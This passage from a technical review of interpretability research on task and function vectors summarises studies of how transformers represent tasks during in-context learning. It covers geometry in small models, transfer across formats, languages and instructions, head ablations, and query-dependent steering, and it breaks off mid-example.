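The work on regression and two-way tasks tests what one vector can do after insertion. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, instead examine how the states in a normal run relate to the averages for all the training tasks. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, linear regression, and Markov chains, which are sequences where each token depends only on the one before. In the main tests, they trained each model on only three tasks, such as three dice with different biases.

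Their task vector θ_k is the mean state for task k late in a sequence, minus the mean over all tasks. This is a layer average with the common part removed. They then tested whether the state at position t has the form

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ β_k θ_k + ν

where μ_t is the mean state at that position and ν depends only on the current token. The weights β_k are never negative and add up to 1, so with three tasks the state lies somewhere in a triangle with the task vectors at its corners.

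According to the theory, each task's weight should equal the probability of that task given the sequence so far. Suppose a model has learned two dice equally often, a fair one and a loaded one that lands on six half the time. After a single six, the probability of the loaded die is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.75. The state should then lie three-quarters of the way from the fair die's vector to the loaded die's.

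In all three settings, the weights followed these probabilities closely as the sequence grew. The formula accounted for nearly all the variation in the states except early in a sequence and in some late layers. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain model, it explained only 60% and 52% of the variation, because the states there also held the model's next prediction.

To test whether the model uses this position, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of each state with a random mixture of task vectors. They compared the output with the ideal prediction for that mixture using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

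| Setting and measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains, KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Regression, root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The match is good but not exact. A control on the Markov chains moved the state within the same plane but attached the weights to the wrong corners, and the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. The individual task vectors therefore matter, not just the plane that contains them.

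These models had much clearer task vectors than the deeper regression models of Yang, Lin and colleagues, who drew new regression weights for every prompt. A model trained on three tasks can store one vector for each and use the prompt to identify which one applies, which isn't possible when every prompt has a new task.

### Tasks outside the training set

For a die that was not in the training data, the best method is to estimate each face's probability from the rolls. If face a has come up n_a times in t rolls, and all biases were equally likely at the start, the ideal estimate is (n_a + 1)/(t + 6). Three task vectors span only a plane, but the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways.

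Yan and colleagues prove that this mismatch eventually forces the states out of the plane. Let k be the dimension of the space spanned by the task vectors and d the number of independent ways in which the predictions can vary. Then, for some new task, the distance of the state from that space is at least

(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1)

Here δ is the model's prediction error, L limits how much predictions can change for a small change in the state, and c and C are constants. The proof counts how many clearly different tasks the state space must hold. Different predictions need states that are some distance apart, and a space of few dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. For the dice, k = 2 and d = 5, so the denominator is about 4.7, compared with 1 if the two dimensions were equal. The guarantee is strong only when d is much larger than k and the model predicts accurately.

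Under the theorem, a researcher could still average the states for a new die to get a task vector, but that vector would not be a mixture of the vectors for familiar dice. The theorem does not give the direction in which the states depart from such mixtures. In experiments, that direction was nearly at right angles to the familiar task vectors.

In those experiments, three main tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the rest. The models treated a new task as a mixture of familiar ones when there were few minor tasks, but shifted towards estimating it from the sequence as the number of minor tasks grew. The shift disappeared when the amount of data per minor task was held constant, so it seems to depend on having too little data to memorise each task.

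Yan and colleagues then removed either the directions of the main task vectors or a separate set of directions they had found by optimising on the minor tasks. The table shows what share of the benefit from context the model lost. A figure above 100% means the model did worse than with no context.

| Setting | Task-vector directions removed: main tasks | Task-vector directions removed: new tasks | Separate directions removed: main tasks | Separate directions removed: new tasks |
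|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 99.6% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions reduced performance on new tasks by only 2–3%. So one model can use largely separate parts of the same state to recognise familiar tasks and to learn new ones. Averages over familiar tasks would miss the part used for new ones.

The evidence from language models is only observational. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models on 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks and on unnatural variants that changed the input word or the answer. As the number of examples grew, states for the ordinary tasks moved towards the matching task vector, while states for the variants stayed nearly at right angles to the space of familiar tasks. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at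 right angles to a given plane, and the study did not use interventions to test whether these models use the two regions differently.

In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given statements by one of three fictional characters. The weight on the vector for the correct character rose from one-third with no statements to 0.95 with 128 statements. This test also involved no intervention.

The account also depends on the model being able to summarise the sequence compactly. It held for Markov chains in which each token depended on up to ten earlier ones. It failed when Yan and colleagues hid a balanced string of 20 brackets among random tokens, with each of the 16,796 possible strings as a task. Where a bracket had to match one much earlier in the string, the last few brackets explained almost none of the variation in the state, the number of brackets still open explained less than half,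 and the whole sequence of brackets so far explained about 97%. Averaging such states discards the history that the model needs to continue the string.

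## Tests across prompt formats, languages and instructions

A vector that makes a model give antonyms might encode "give the opposite", or something narrower, such as "give the opposite, in English, straight after a colon". Researchers cannot distinguish these by testing the vector on prompts like those used to build it, so they insert it into prompts that pose the same task in a different form.

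### New templates and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on GPT-J. They applied function vectors from their original template to 20 new templates with different labels and separators around the word pairs. Across their six main tasks, the vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, and accuracy on shuffled-label prompts from 32.3% to 76.2%. The same method had reached 57.5% and 90.8% on the original template, about 18 and 15 percentage points higher. Results on the new templates also varied much more, with standard deviations of 14 to 17 points.

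They then put query words into ordinary sentences instead of the question-and-answer layout. The table shows how often GPT-J produced the right antonym within five tokens.

| Text before the answer (x is the query) | No vector | Antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
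| Two sentences about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

A word with the same meaning would fit the last sentence, but the steered model gave the opposite about half the time. Todd and colleagues found that vectors for all six tasks worked about as well in sentences as on zero-shot prompts. The scoring is fairly generous, since an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the five tokens.

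Some effects went beyond the original task. GPT-J normally continued "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours". In another case, it translated the query word and then continued in French. The vector came from prompts with one-word answers, so it seems to have carried a broader signal to use French. However, the method adds the vector again at every generated token, which would also keep the model writing in French.

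### The same concept as a multiple-choice question

In all these tests, the model continues the prompt with a word. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the prompts more. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. They presented each concept in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. The multiple-choice prompts give a word and four lettered options, then end in an opening bracket, so the answer is a letter. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

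Opiełka and colleagues selected attention heads in two ways. The first used the average indirect effect, averaged over all three formats. The second used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience for finding which inputs a system represents in similar ways, and applied it to each head.

1. Record the head's output at the last token of 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of concept and format.
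2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts, which gives 550,725 values.
3. Label each pair 1 if both prompts show the same concept and 0 if they don't, ignoring the format.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the labels.

A head scores high if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar across English, French and multiple-choice versions but differ from its outputs for plural prompts. The concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. It is built in the same way as a function vector, except for how the heads are chosen.

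The two methods selected almost entirely different heads near the top of their rankings. The table gives the number of heads in common.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The rankings are still related, since their lists of 100 heads overlap roughly three times as much as random lists would. Two random lists would share about ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024, and about two in the larger Llama, which has 5,120.

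Function vectors grouped by format. In the larger Llama, function vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different concepts. Function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity near zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, although those from the same type of question still had a mean similarity of 0.55. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself instead of its letter.

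Function vectors for the same concept in different formats can be nearly orthogonal without encoding something like "antonym in multiple choice". Opiełka and colleagues argue otherwise, because they expect a concept shared across formats to show up as cosine similarity. For a counterexample, suppose a vector has four coordinates, one each for open-ended format, multiple-choice format, antonyms and plurals.

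| Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Antonym, multiple choice | (0, 3, 1, 0) |
| Plural, open-ended | (3, 0, 0, 1) |

The two open-ended vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.90 and the two antonym vectors have one of 0.10, close to the measured values. The antonym vectors' similarity is low even though their antonym part is identical, because that part is small compared with the format part. Subtracting each format's average over all concepts would show whether the real vectors also have such a shared part.

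There is some evidence that function-vector heads can transfer useful information between prompt formats, though not between every pair. Using the larger Llama, Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's output in one format and patched it into corrupted prompts in another. On open-ended English prompts, patching a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, and patching from French prompts raised it by up to 0.41. The heads with the largest effects were mostly the function-vector heads identified earlier, and included none of the top five concept-vector heads. Patching open-ended outputs into multiple-choice prompts had an effect of at most 0.02.

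### Steering with function vectors and concept vectors

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one concept, two examples of English-French translation, and then a query. Without steering, the models tended to translate the query. The researchers tried to steer them to follow the other concept instead.

Given the query "salty", the larger Llama assigned a 49% probability to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most after adding antonym vectors from each format, with the rise in percentage points.

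| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French prompts | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet, so the French function vector encoded both the antonym task and the instruction to answer in French. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model output an opening bracket. This fits the patching results if a multiple-choice vector contains a small antonym part and a larger format part. Patching replaces one head's output at its normal size, but this steering test added the sum of five heads' outputs multiplied by ten, which may have let the format part dominate.

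Function vectors from matching prompts usually had the largest effects across the seven concepts. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but these changed less with the source format. Opiełka and colleagues also compared the full output distributions after steering with matching and mismatched vectors, and found that the two distributions were more similar for concept vectors. This measure favours weak vectors, because a vector with no effect would leave the distributions identical. But in the "salty" example, the concept vectors were nearly as strong as the best function vector, so weakness cannot explain all of their consistency.

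A test in Spanish suggests that the output language depends on the prompt rather than on the concept vector. The prompt's examples mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English, and the concept vector came from English antonym prompts. The vector made the model more likely to give Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but, unlike function vectors, they do not start one. They are therefore poor evidence for a general representation that drives in-context learning. Some heads can represent a concept stably while the model relies on other heads to produce the answer.

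### Removing the heads that represent a pattern

A head that has no effect in a patching test may still contribute to normal performance. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* by removing heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns. For example, the next item in AAABAAA is B, whatever words or symbols stand for A and B.

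Pinier and colleagues scored each head on three measures: its causal effect on the answer, how consistently it represented a pattern across alphabets and answer formats, and how closely its outputs matched brain activity. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain activity of people solving the same patterns. The researchers then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads.

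| Heads removed in order of | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect (function-vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the pattern (concept-vector heads) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing concept-vector heads did more damage than random removal in every model, so the earlier suggestion that they play no causal role was too strong. Their own contribution is less clear. The two rankings overlap more further down, so removing a fifth of all heads probably also removed many function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt kept heads that ranked high on the other measure when they removed induction heads, but the main comparison here did not.

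The ranking by causal effect used open-ended prompts and the removal test used multiple choice, so the same heads matter in both formats. This agrees with the cross-format patching results. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 of these heads cut accuracy from 71.5% to zero. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the removal must have impaired the model's ability to give an answer in the right form, not only its ability to identify the pattern.

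A smaller test showed that a model can do worse at a task even when its concept-vector heads still contain enough information to identify the pattern. Pinier and colleagues found a group of heads that attend mainly to repeated items, and removed the 130 heads that did this most clearly from Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of later concept-vector heads.

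Similarity to brain activity barely predicted causal effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 across heads. One common group of heads attended to the item that appeared only once, and people also tended to look at that item. Removing these heads did less harm than removing random heads over most of the range.

### Different wordings of one task

Nadaf's tests of template transfer seem to contradict the findings on format. They cover 4,032 ordered pairs of source and target templates, 56 per task in each of the six models. The table shows results for the original Llama 3.1 8B on tasks where the vectors worked.

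| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Capitalisation | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| Colour of an object | 0.03 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
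| First letter | 0.17 | 0.357 | 0.340 |

The templates came in four styles, ranging from "antonym({X}) =" to "What is the antonym of {X}?". Changing the template lowered scores on the strongest tasks by less than 0.10, except for translation into Spanish. In the Gemma models, scores on the plural task stayed above 0.99. Transfer between styles was no worse than transfer within a style.

The choice of source template mattered more. In the original Llama, antonym accuracy with a vector from the same template ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. Vectors that worked well on their own template also worked well on others, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 in the six models. Vectors that failed to transfer had usually worked poorly on their own template too.

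These results look much better than those of Opiełka and colleagues for several reasons. Nadaf's templates all name or describe the task, so the model depends less on the vector. The original Llama already gave the right plural, past tense, antonym or Spanish word about half the time without a vector. The loss from using a vector from another template is larger when measured as gains over that baseline. For Spanish, a vector from the same template adds 27 points, while one from another template adds 10.

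The capitals and colours tasks are better evidence of transfer, since accuracy without a vector was only 0.08 for capitals and 0.03 for colours. But the model may have understood the question without beginning its reply with the answer, in which case the vector could have helped mainly by making it answer at once. Comparing templates within a task cannot rule this out. Adding a vector from a different task that needs the same kind of short answer would be a useful control.

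The vectors are also built differently. Nadaf computes difference-in-means vectors from prompts that share a template, which cancels much of the template's contribution, as if the 3 had been removed from each vector in the toy example. Opiełka and colleagues simply sum head outputs, so their function vectors still contain the format part.

Finally, the format changes are smaller, because Nadaf's templates are all in English and all ask for the answer itself, not the letter of a multiple-choice option. The vectors are correspondingly similar. By Nadaf's counts, the vectors for roughly 60–90% of template pairs in each model had a cosine similarity above 0.80.

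Within this range, cosine similarity barely predicted transfer accuracy. The correlation between them ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across the six models. In a regression that already accounted for the task, adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation. Judging by the sample sizes, each pair was counted once for every layer tested, including layers where no vector would work. Even nearly identical vectors fail at those layers, which weakens the correlation. The result is a good reason not to judge a vector by cosine similarity alone, but it doesn't show how well nearly orthogonal vectors would transfer, because few of the pairs were close to orthogonal.

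### From one target language to others

Translation tasks offer another way to separate parts of a vector, because English-to-X tasks all share the instruction to translate but differ in the language of the answer. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, which hints that function vectors encode the language only loosely.

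Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested this directly in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya. They built function vectors from English-French, English-German and English-Spanish word pairs, and inserted each into zero-shot prompts for 120 other English words. They then measured how far each word's correct translation in ten languages rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

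The translations moved up the ranking in all ten languages, including seven that were not used to make any vector. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. Translations into Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese gained the most places, but they also started much lower. With the vector added, the tokens that gained most probability often came from several languages. For "password", Gemma's largest gains were for Italian, French and Spanish words. In Llama, the Spanish "contraseña" gained 21 percentage points, while Chinese, Japanese and Czech words gained half a point or less.

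Shared attention heads could explain the transfer. Of the top ten heads for each translation direction, eight were shared across directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Kharlapenko and colleagues had found a similar pattern in sparse features. Translation tasks shared one feature and seemed to need another for the language.

Laiyk and colleagues also removed the vector's direction from the model's states. If u is the vector scaled to length one, the edited state is

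h̃ = h − α (h · u) u

where α sets how much of the component along u to remove. Correct translations fell in the ranking, including those in languages other than the one that had supplied the vector. Accuracy on 11 standard benchmarks, such as questions about science and common sense, never changed by more than 3 percentage points. The direction is therefore not essential to the model's general abilities. But the benchmarks contain no short word tasks like antonyms or plurals, so the direction could serve those as well as translation.

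With the vector added, Gemma also favoured "eatery" for "restaurant" and "laptop" for "notebook", which are related English words, not translations. Part of the signal may therefore be no more specific than "give another word for this". Such a signal would raise the rank of translations in every language, at least from very low positions. The ranking measure cannot separate this effect from translation, because it counts a climb from 10,000th place to 5,000th as a large improvement even though the model still won't output the word. Testing a vector from a non-translation task on the same words would show how much of the gain is specific to translation.

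### Examples and written instructions

A prompt can also state the task instead of giving examples of it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors from ten-example prompts with vectors from written instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". They used about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. They generated the instructions with Llama 3.1 405B and computed each tested model's instruction vectors from the five instructions that worked best for that model.

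Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so measuring a head's causal effect required a different kind of corrupted prompt. Davidson and colleagues replaced each instruction with text of similar length and probability: random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They averaged each head's effect over all three and kept the 20 heads with the highest averages.

Vectors from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked better in post-trained models, and worked poorly in the original Llama 3.1 8B at the standard layer. Both kinds of vector did worse outside the setting that matched their source, but the drop was larger for instruction vectors, which performed poorly on shuffled-label prompts.

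The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. This is far more than the one or fewer expected by chance, but most of the heads still differ. Some of the difference may come from the corrupted prompts. Shuffling the labels in examples hides only the mapping, whereas replacing an instruction with random text removes nearly all information about the task, so heads that signal what kind of answer to give can also score well. Davidson and colleagues found that the choice of corrupted instruction made little difference to which heads ranked highest, although the results for one of the three types differed from those for the other two.

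They next tested each set of heads on the other kind of prompt. The table shows how many percentage points the average head in each set added to the probability of the right answer.

| Model | Example prompts: example heads | Example prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
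| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction heads are more useful on example prompts than example heads are on instruction prompts, because the first effect (0.29) is larger than the second (0.18), and the other models show the same order. However, the top heads generally have larger effects on example prompts. The order reverses when each effect is measured relative to that of the heads chosen for that kind of prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, instruction heads have 21% of the effect of example heads on example prompts, while example heads have 50% of the effect of instruction heads on instruction prompts. The other three models show the same reversal.

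The accuracy results give their conclusion more support. In most comparisons, a vector made from instruction heads and their outputs on example prompts gave higher accuracy than one made from example heads and their outputs on instruction prompts. But the advantage might come from the outputs rather than the choice of heads, because examples could produce a stronger signal in any set of heads.

Adding both vectors at the same layer generally raised accuracy more than adding either one alone, again except in the original Llama 3.1 8B. The gain could come from different information in the examples and instructions, or from the larger intervention that two vectors make. When Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, some models did about as well as with the two different vectors. The combination had a clearer advantage when they chose the best layer for each model or tested the vectors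 outside their matching settings. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from combining different information, though the experiments do not show how much.

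## Tests across tasks and inputs: where a single average falls short

A vector that still works when the prompt is reworded can fail on other tasks. Even on a task where it scores well on average, it may have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many inputs.

### Which tasks respond

Before running experiments, Nadaf predicted how well difference-in-means vectors would work on each of 12 tasks. The predicted accuracies were moderate for facts and regular grammar, and close to zero for most tasks that depend on a word's spelling. The table compares six of the predictions with the measured accuracies in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, averaged over eight templates at the best layer and strength.

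| Task | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.82–0.98 |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Category of a word | 0.25–0.45 | 0.09–0.90 |
| Capitalisation | 0.00–0.05 | 0.03–0.87 |
| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Reversing a word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.03–0.39 |

Grammar did far better than expected in every model, and two of the three spelling tasks worked in most models. Nadaf suggests that models of this size may have learned such operations as patterns over whole tokens, without working through the letters. Reversing a word is harder to learn that way. The scoring also allowed only five tokens per answer, which may have lowered the result for reversal because a reversed word can need more.

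The type of task alone explains little about whether a vector works, since vectors for the same task can succeed in one model and fail in another. This is probably because, as Nadaf argues, a vector can only trigger what the model can already do.

Nadaf's correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between accuracy with and without the vector fit this account, but they are partly built into the comparison. A vector that changed nothing would leave every task at its starting accuracy, and the correlation would be perfect. The gain over the starting accuracy is a cleaner measure. On the nine tasks where vectors worked in the original Llama, Nadaf's figures give a correlation of only about −0.1 between the gain and the starting accuracy. Capitals rose from 0.08 to 0.67, while synonyms rose only from 0.20 to 0.36. (The other three tasks might raise the correlation, since vectors did little for them.)

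Accuracy without examples is also a poor measure of ability, because a model that can name a capital may not do so when nothing in the prompt calls for a one-word answer. Accuracy with real examples is a better measure. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* compared it with the accuracy of task vectors in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using vectors from prompts with up to 32 examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, adding examples improved the accuracy of the vectors about as much as that of the model's ordinary answers.

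The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got much better at both with more examples, but even with 32 examples the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy. So a model can have an ability that a vector fails to trigger. Counting may need a tally that the model builds up over several layers or tokens, and overwriting one state could erase part of it. Qwen3 models also had trouble with counting and with translation into French, which works in many other models.

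### Open-ended tasks

Almost all of these tasks have one-word answers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) covers a much wider range. Its tasks come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample answers, and include classifying, rewriting, translating and describing. Two Qwen models wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each of 3,096 instructions.

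This study tested Llama 3 8B with task vectors that each came from a single prompt of seven examples, so it did not average activations. It replaced the state at the arrow after a new input with the task vector and let the model write a full answer. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 10 for format and, separately, for correctness. Layer 15 worked best in a search on 1,000 of the tasks, but the average correctness score there was still below 3.

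With the vector, the model did some tasks well, such as translating a sentence into French, labelling "World Cup football results" as sports, and turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." It failed to say what type of thing a banana, a pen and a shark are, and instead repeated the three words in different orders. It also failed to label the parts of speech in a sentence. It could do both of these tasks with real examples.

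Answer length can't be the whole explanation, since the French translation was long too. But the first few French words a model writes make further French likely, whereas a labelling task needs a new decision for each item. Format scores were higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues think this may happen when the model represents that the answer should come from a set of labels, but not what each label stands for.

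A low score could mean that the vector contains the whole task along with too much noise, or that part of the task is stored elsewhere. To find out which, Tikhonov and colleagues had the language model turn descriptions of cars into structured records of each car's colour, city and model. They compared a single vector at the arrow with a separate vector for each part of the record. Each of these separate vectors was the state at the matching punctuation mark in the last example, such as the colon before the colour. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

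| Next token | No vector | One vector, at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour itself | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city itself | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model itself | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow made essentially no difference. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because the states at the other positions came from the same kind of prompt and worked well.

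The table's results for field names are less informative than those for field values. Every example uses the same names, so a state that only carried "color comes next" would score highly. The values, such as colours and cities, differ between the example and the new description, so a vector that copied the old answer would be wrong. In a worked example, the state before the colour made the language model give the right colour, but the states before the city and the model did not. Each state therefore seems to hold an instruction for one field.

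### Answers that combine several tasks

The same pattern appeared in the just-in-time experiments when a prompt combined unrelated tasks. For example, the model might have to give an antonym for the first word, a capital for the second and a French translation for the third. Inserting a task vector at the final colon usually produced only the first answer. The vector's effect lasted longer on some tasks that apply one operation throughout, such as giving the antonyms of three words in a row.

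To look for the later tasks, the researchers overwrote the states at the commas before the second and third answers. The replacement states came from either the final colon or the matching comma in a prompt with eight examples. The table gives the accuracy of the answer right after the altered comma.

| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
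| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The model seems to form a usable representation of each task only just before that task's answer. Answers after the next one were correct less than 2% of the time, so a comma's state also covers only one step. The accuracies are lower than for the same tasks done separately, perhaps because some of the information stays at the colon.

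Averaging over more prompts would therefore not help if all the states came from the colon, because the average would only represent the first task with less noise. Todd and colleagues add the vector at every generated token, which can keep a model writing in French, but here it would repeat the first task when the model should move on to the second.

### Recognising the task and being able to transfer it

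The same study tested whether other tokens in the prompt encode the task. The prompts used a fixed layout with the letters Q and A, colons and line breaks. The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify which of the 14 simple tasks a prompt showed, using only the state at a single layout token. They used 100 instances per task and kept a quarter for testing. Once the prompt contained a full example, the classifiers were almost always right, whichever layout token they used.

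Accuracy in telling tasks apart stayed high even for nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list or choosing its first item, so differences in wording can't fully explain it. But when the researchers moved a state from one of these tokens to the same token in a prompt without examples, the model almost never did the task. Moving the state worked reliably only at the colon just before the answer.

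This looks like information that is present but unused. However, the insertion test could fail even if the information were usable, because a state placed at the letter Q affects the answer only if a later attention head reads from that position. In support of this possibility, the state from the colon after the Q partly restored the task when the researchers inserted it at the final colon.

The representations also overlap. When applied to the final colon, classifiers trained on the other tokens still identified every simple task and 75–81% of the list tasks, where guessing would give about 3%. A researcher who trains a classifier to find "the task vector" could therefore find a signal that runs through the whole prompt, most of which cannot start the task.

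### Tasks that depend on sentence structure

Finding an antonym or a capital depends on a single word, but *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tests tasks that require the model to analyse a sentence. Given "I do not call customer service often", one task is to find the negation word and another is to identify its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The sentences come from product and service reviews, and the models are GPT-J and Qwen3-4B.

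On test items that the models answered correctly with ten examples, vectors for finding the negation word scored about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for finding the negation's scope scored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the form of the answer. Task vectors did better on scope than function vectors.

The good result may simply come from a vector that makes the word "not" more likely. Always answering "not" would be right 64.7% of the time on the full test set, slightly more often than either model was with ten examples (62.0% and 64.3%). If "not" is also the most common answer among the items the models got right, such a vector would score well. Scope has no such fixed answer, since the words differ in every sentence.

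Part of the difficulty with scope comes from the models themselves. With ten examples, GPT-J correctly copied out the affected words in 56.9% of sentences but correctly bracketed them in only 22.6%. The vector tests exclude items that the models got wrong, so weak performance with examples doesn't directly lower the vector's score, but it could mean that the model has a less consistent representation of the task to average.

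### When the right correction depends on the query

Adding one fixed vector assumes that the examples change the model's state in about the same way for every query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested this assumption at the last layer. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 256 queries, once with 30 examples in the prompt and once without, and recorded the change in the final state for each query:

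Δ_j = h_j (with examples) − h_j (without examples)

They then compared three ways of predicting the change for a new query x, whose state without examples is h(x):

constant: v = the mean of all the Δ_j

linear: v(x) = W h(x)

nonlinear: v(x) = the output of a small neural network that receives h(x)

The constant version is an ordinary difference-in-means vector. The linear version chooses the matrix W to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries. Its solution has a useful property, which is that the prediction for any query is a weighted sum of the changes already measured:

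v(x) = w_1(x) Δ_1 + w_2(x) Δ_2 + … + w_256(x) Δ_256

Averaging gives every Δ_j the same weight of 1/256, while the linear method gives each query its own weights. The linear method also requires more storage. For states of 4,096 numbers, W has about 16.8 million entries, compared with 4,096 for the average vector.

The table shows average accuracy on eight classification datasets, along with two standard vectors that Kwon and colleagues inserted at earlier layers.

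| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 63.5% |
| Constant vector, last layer | 55.7% |
| Function vector, earlier layer | 66.8% |
| Task vector, earlier layer | 70.8% |
| Linear function of the query | 75.2% |
| Two-layer network | 77.7% |
| 16-layer network | 79.4% |
| 30 real examples | 82.7% |

The constant vector did worse than no vector. To see how this can happen, suppose a model labels two reviews, and its score for each is how much it favors "positive" over "negative", so a score above zero means "positive".

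| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Real examples | +4 | −2 |
| Average change (+1) added | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Change proportional to the original score | +3 | −3 |

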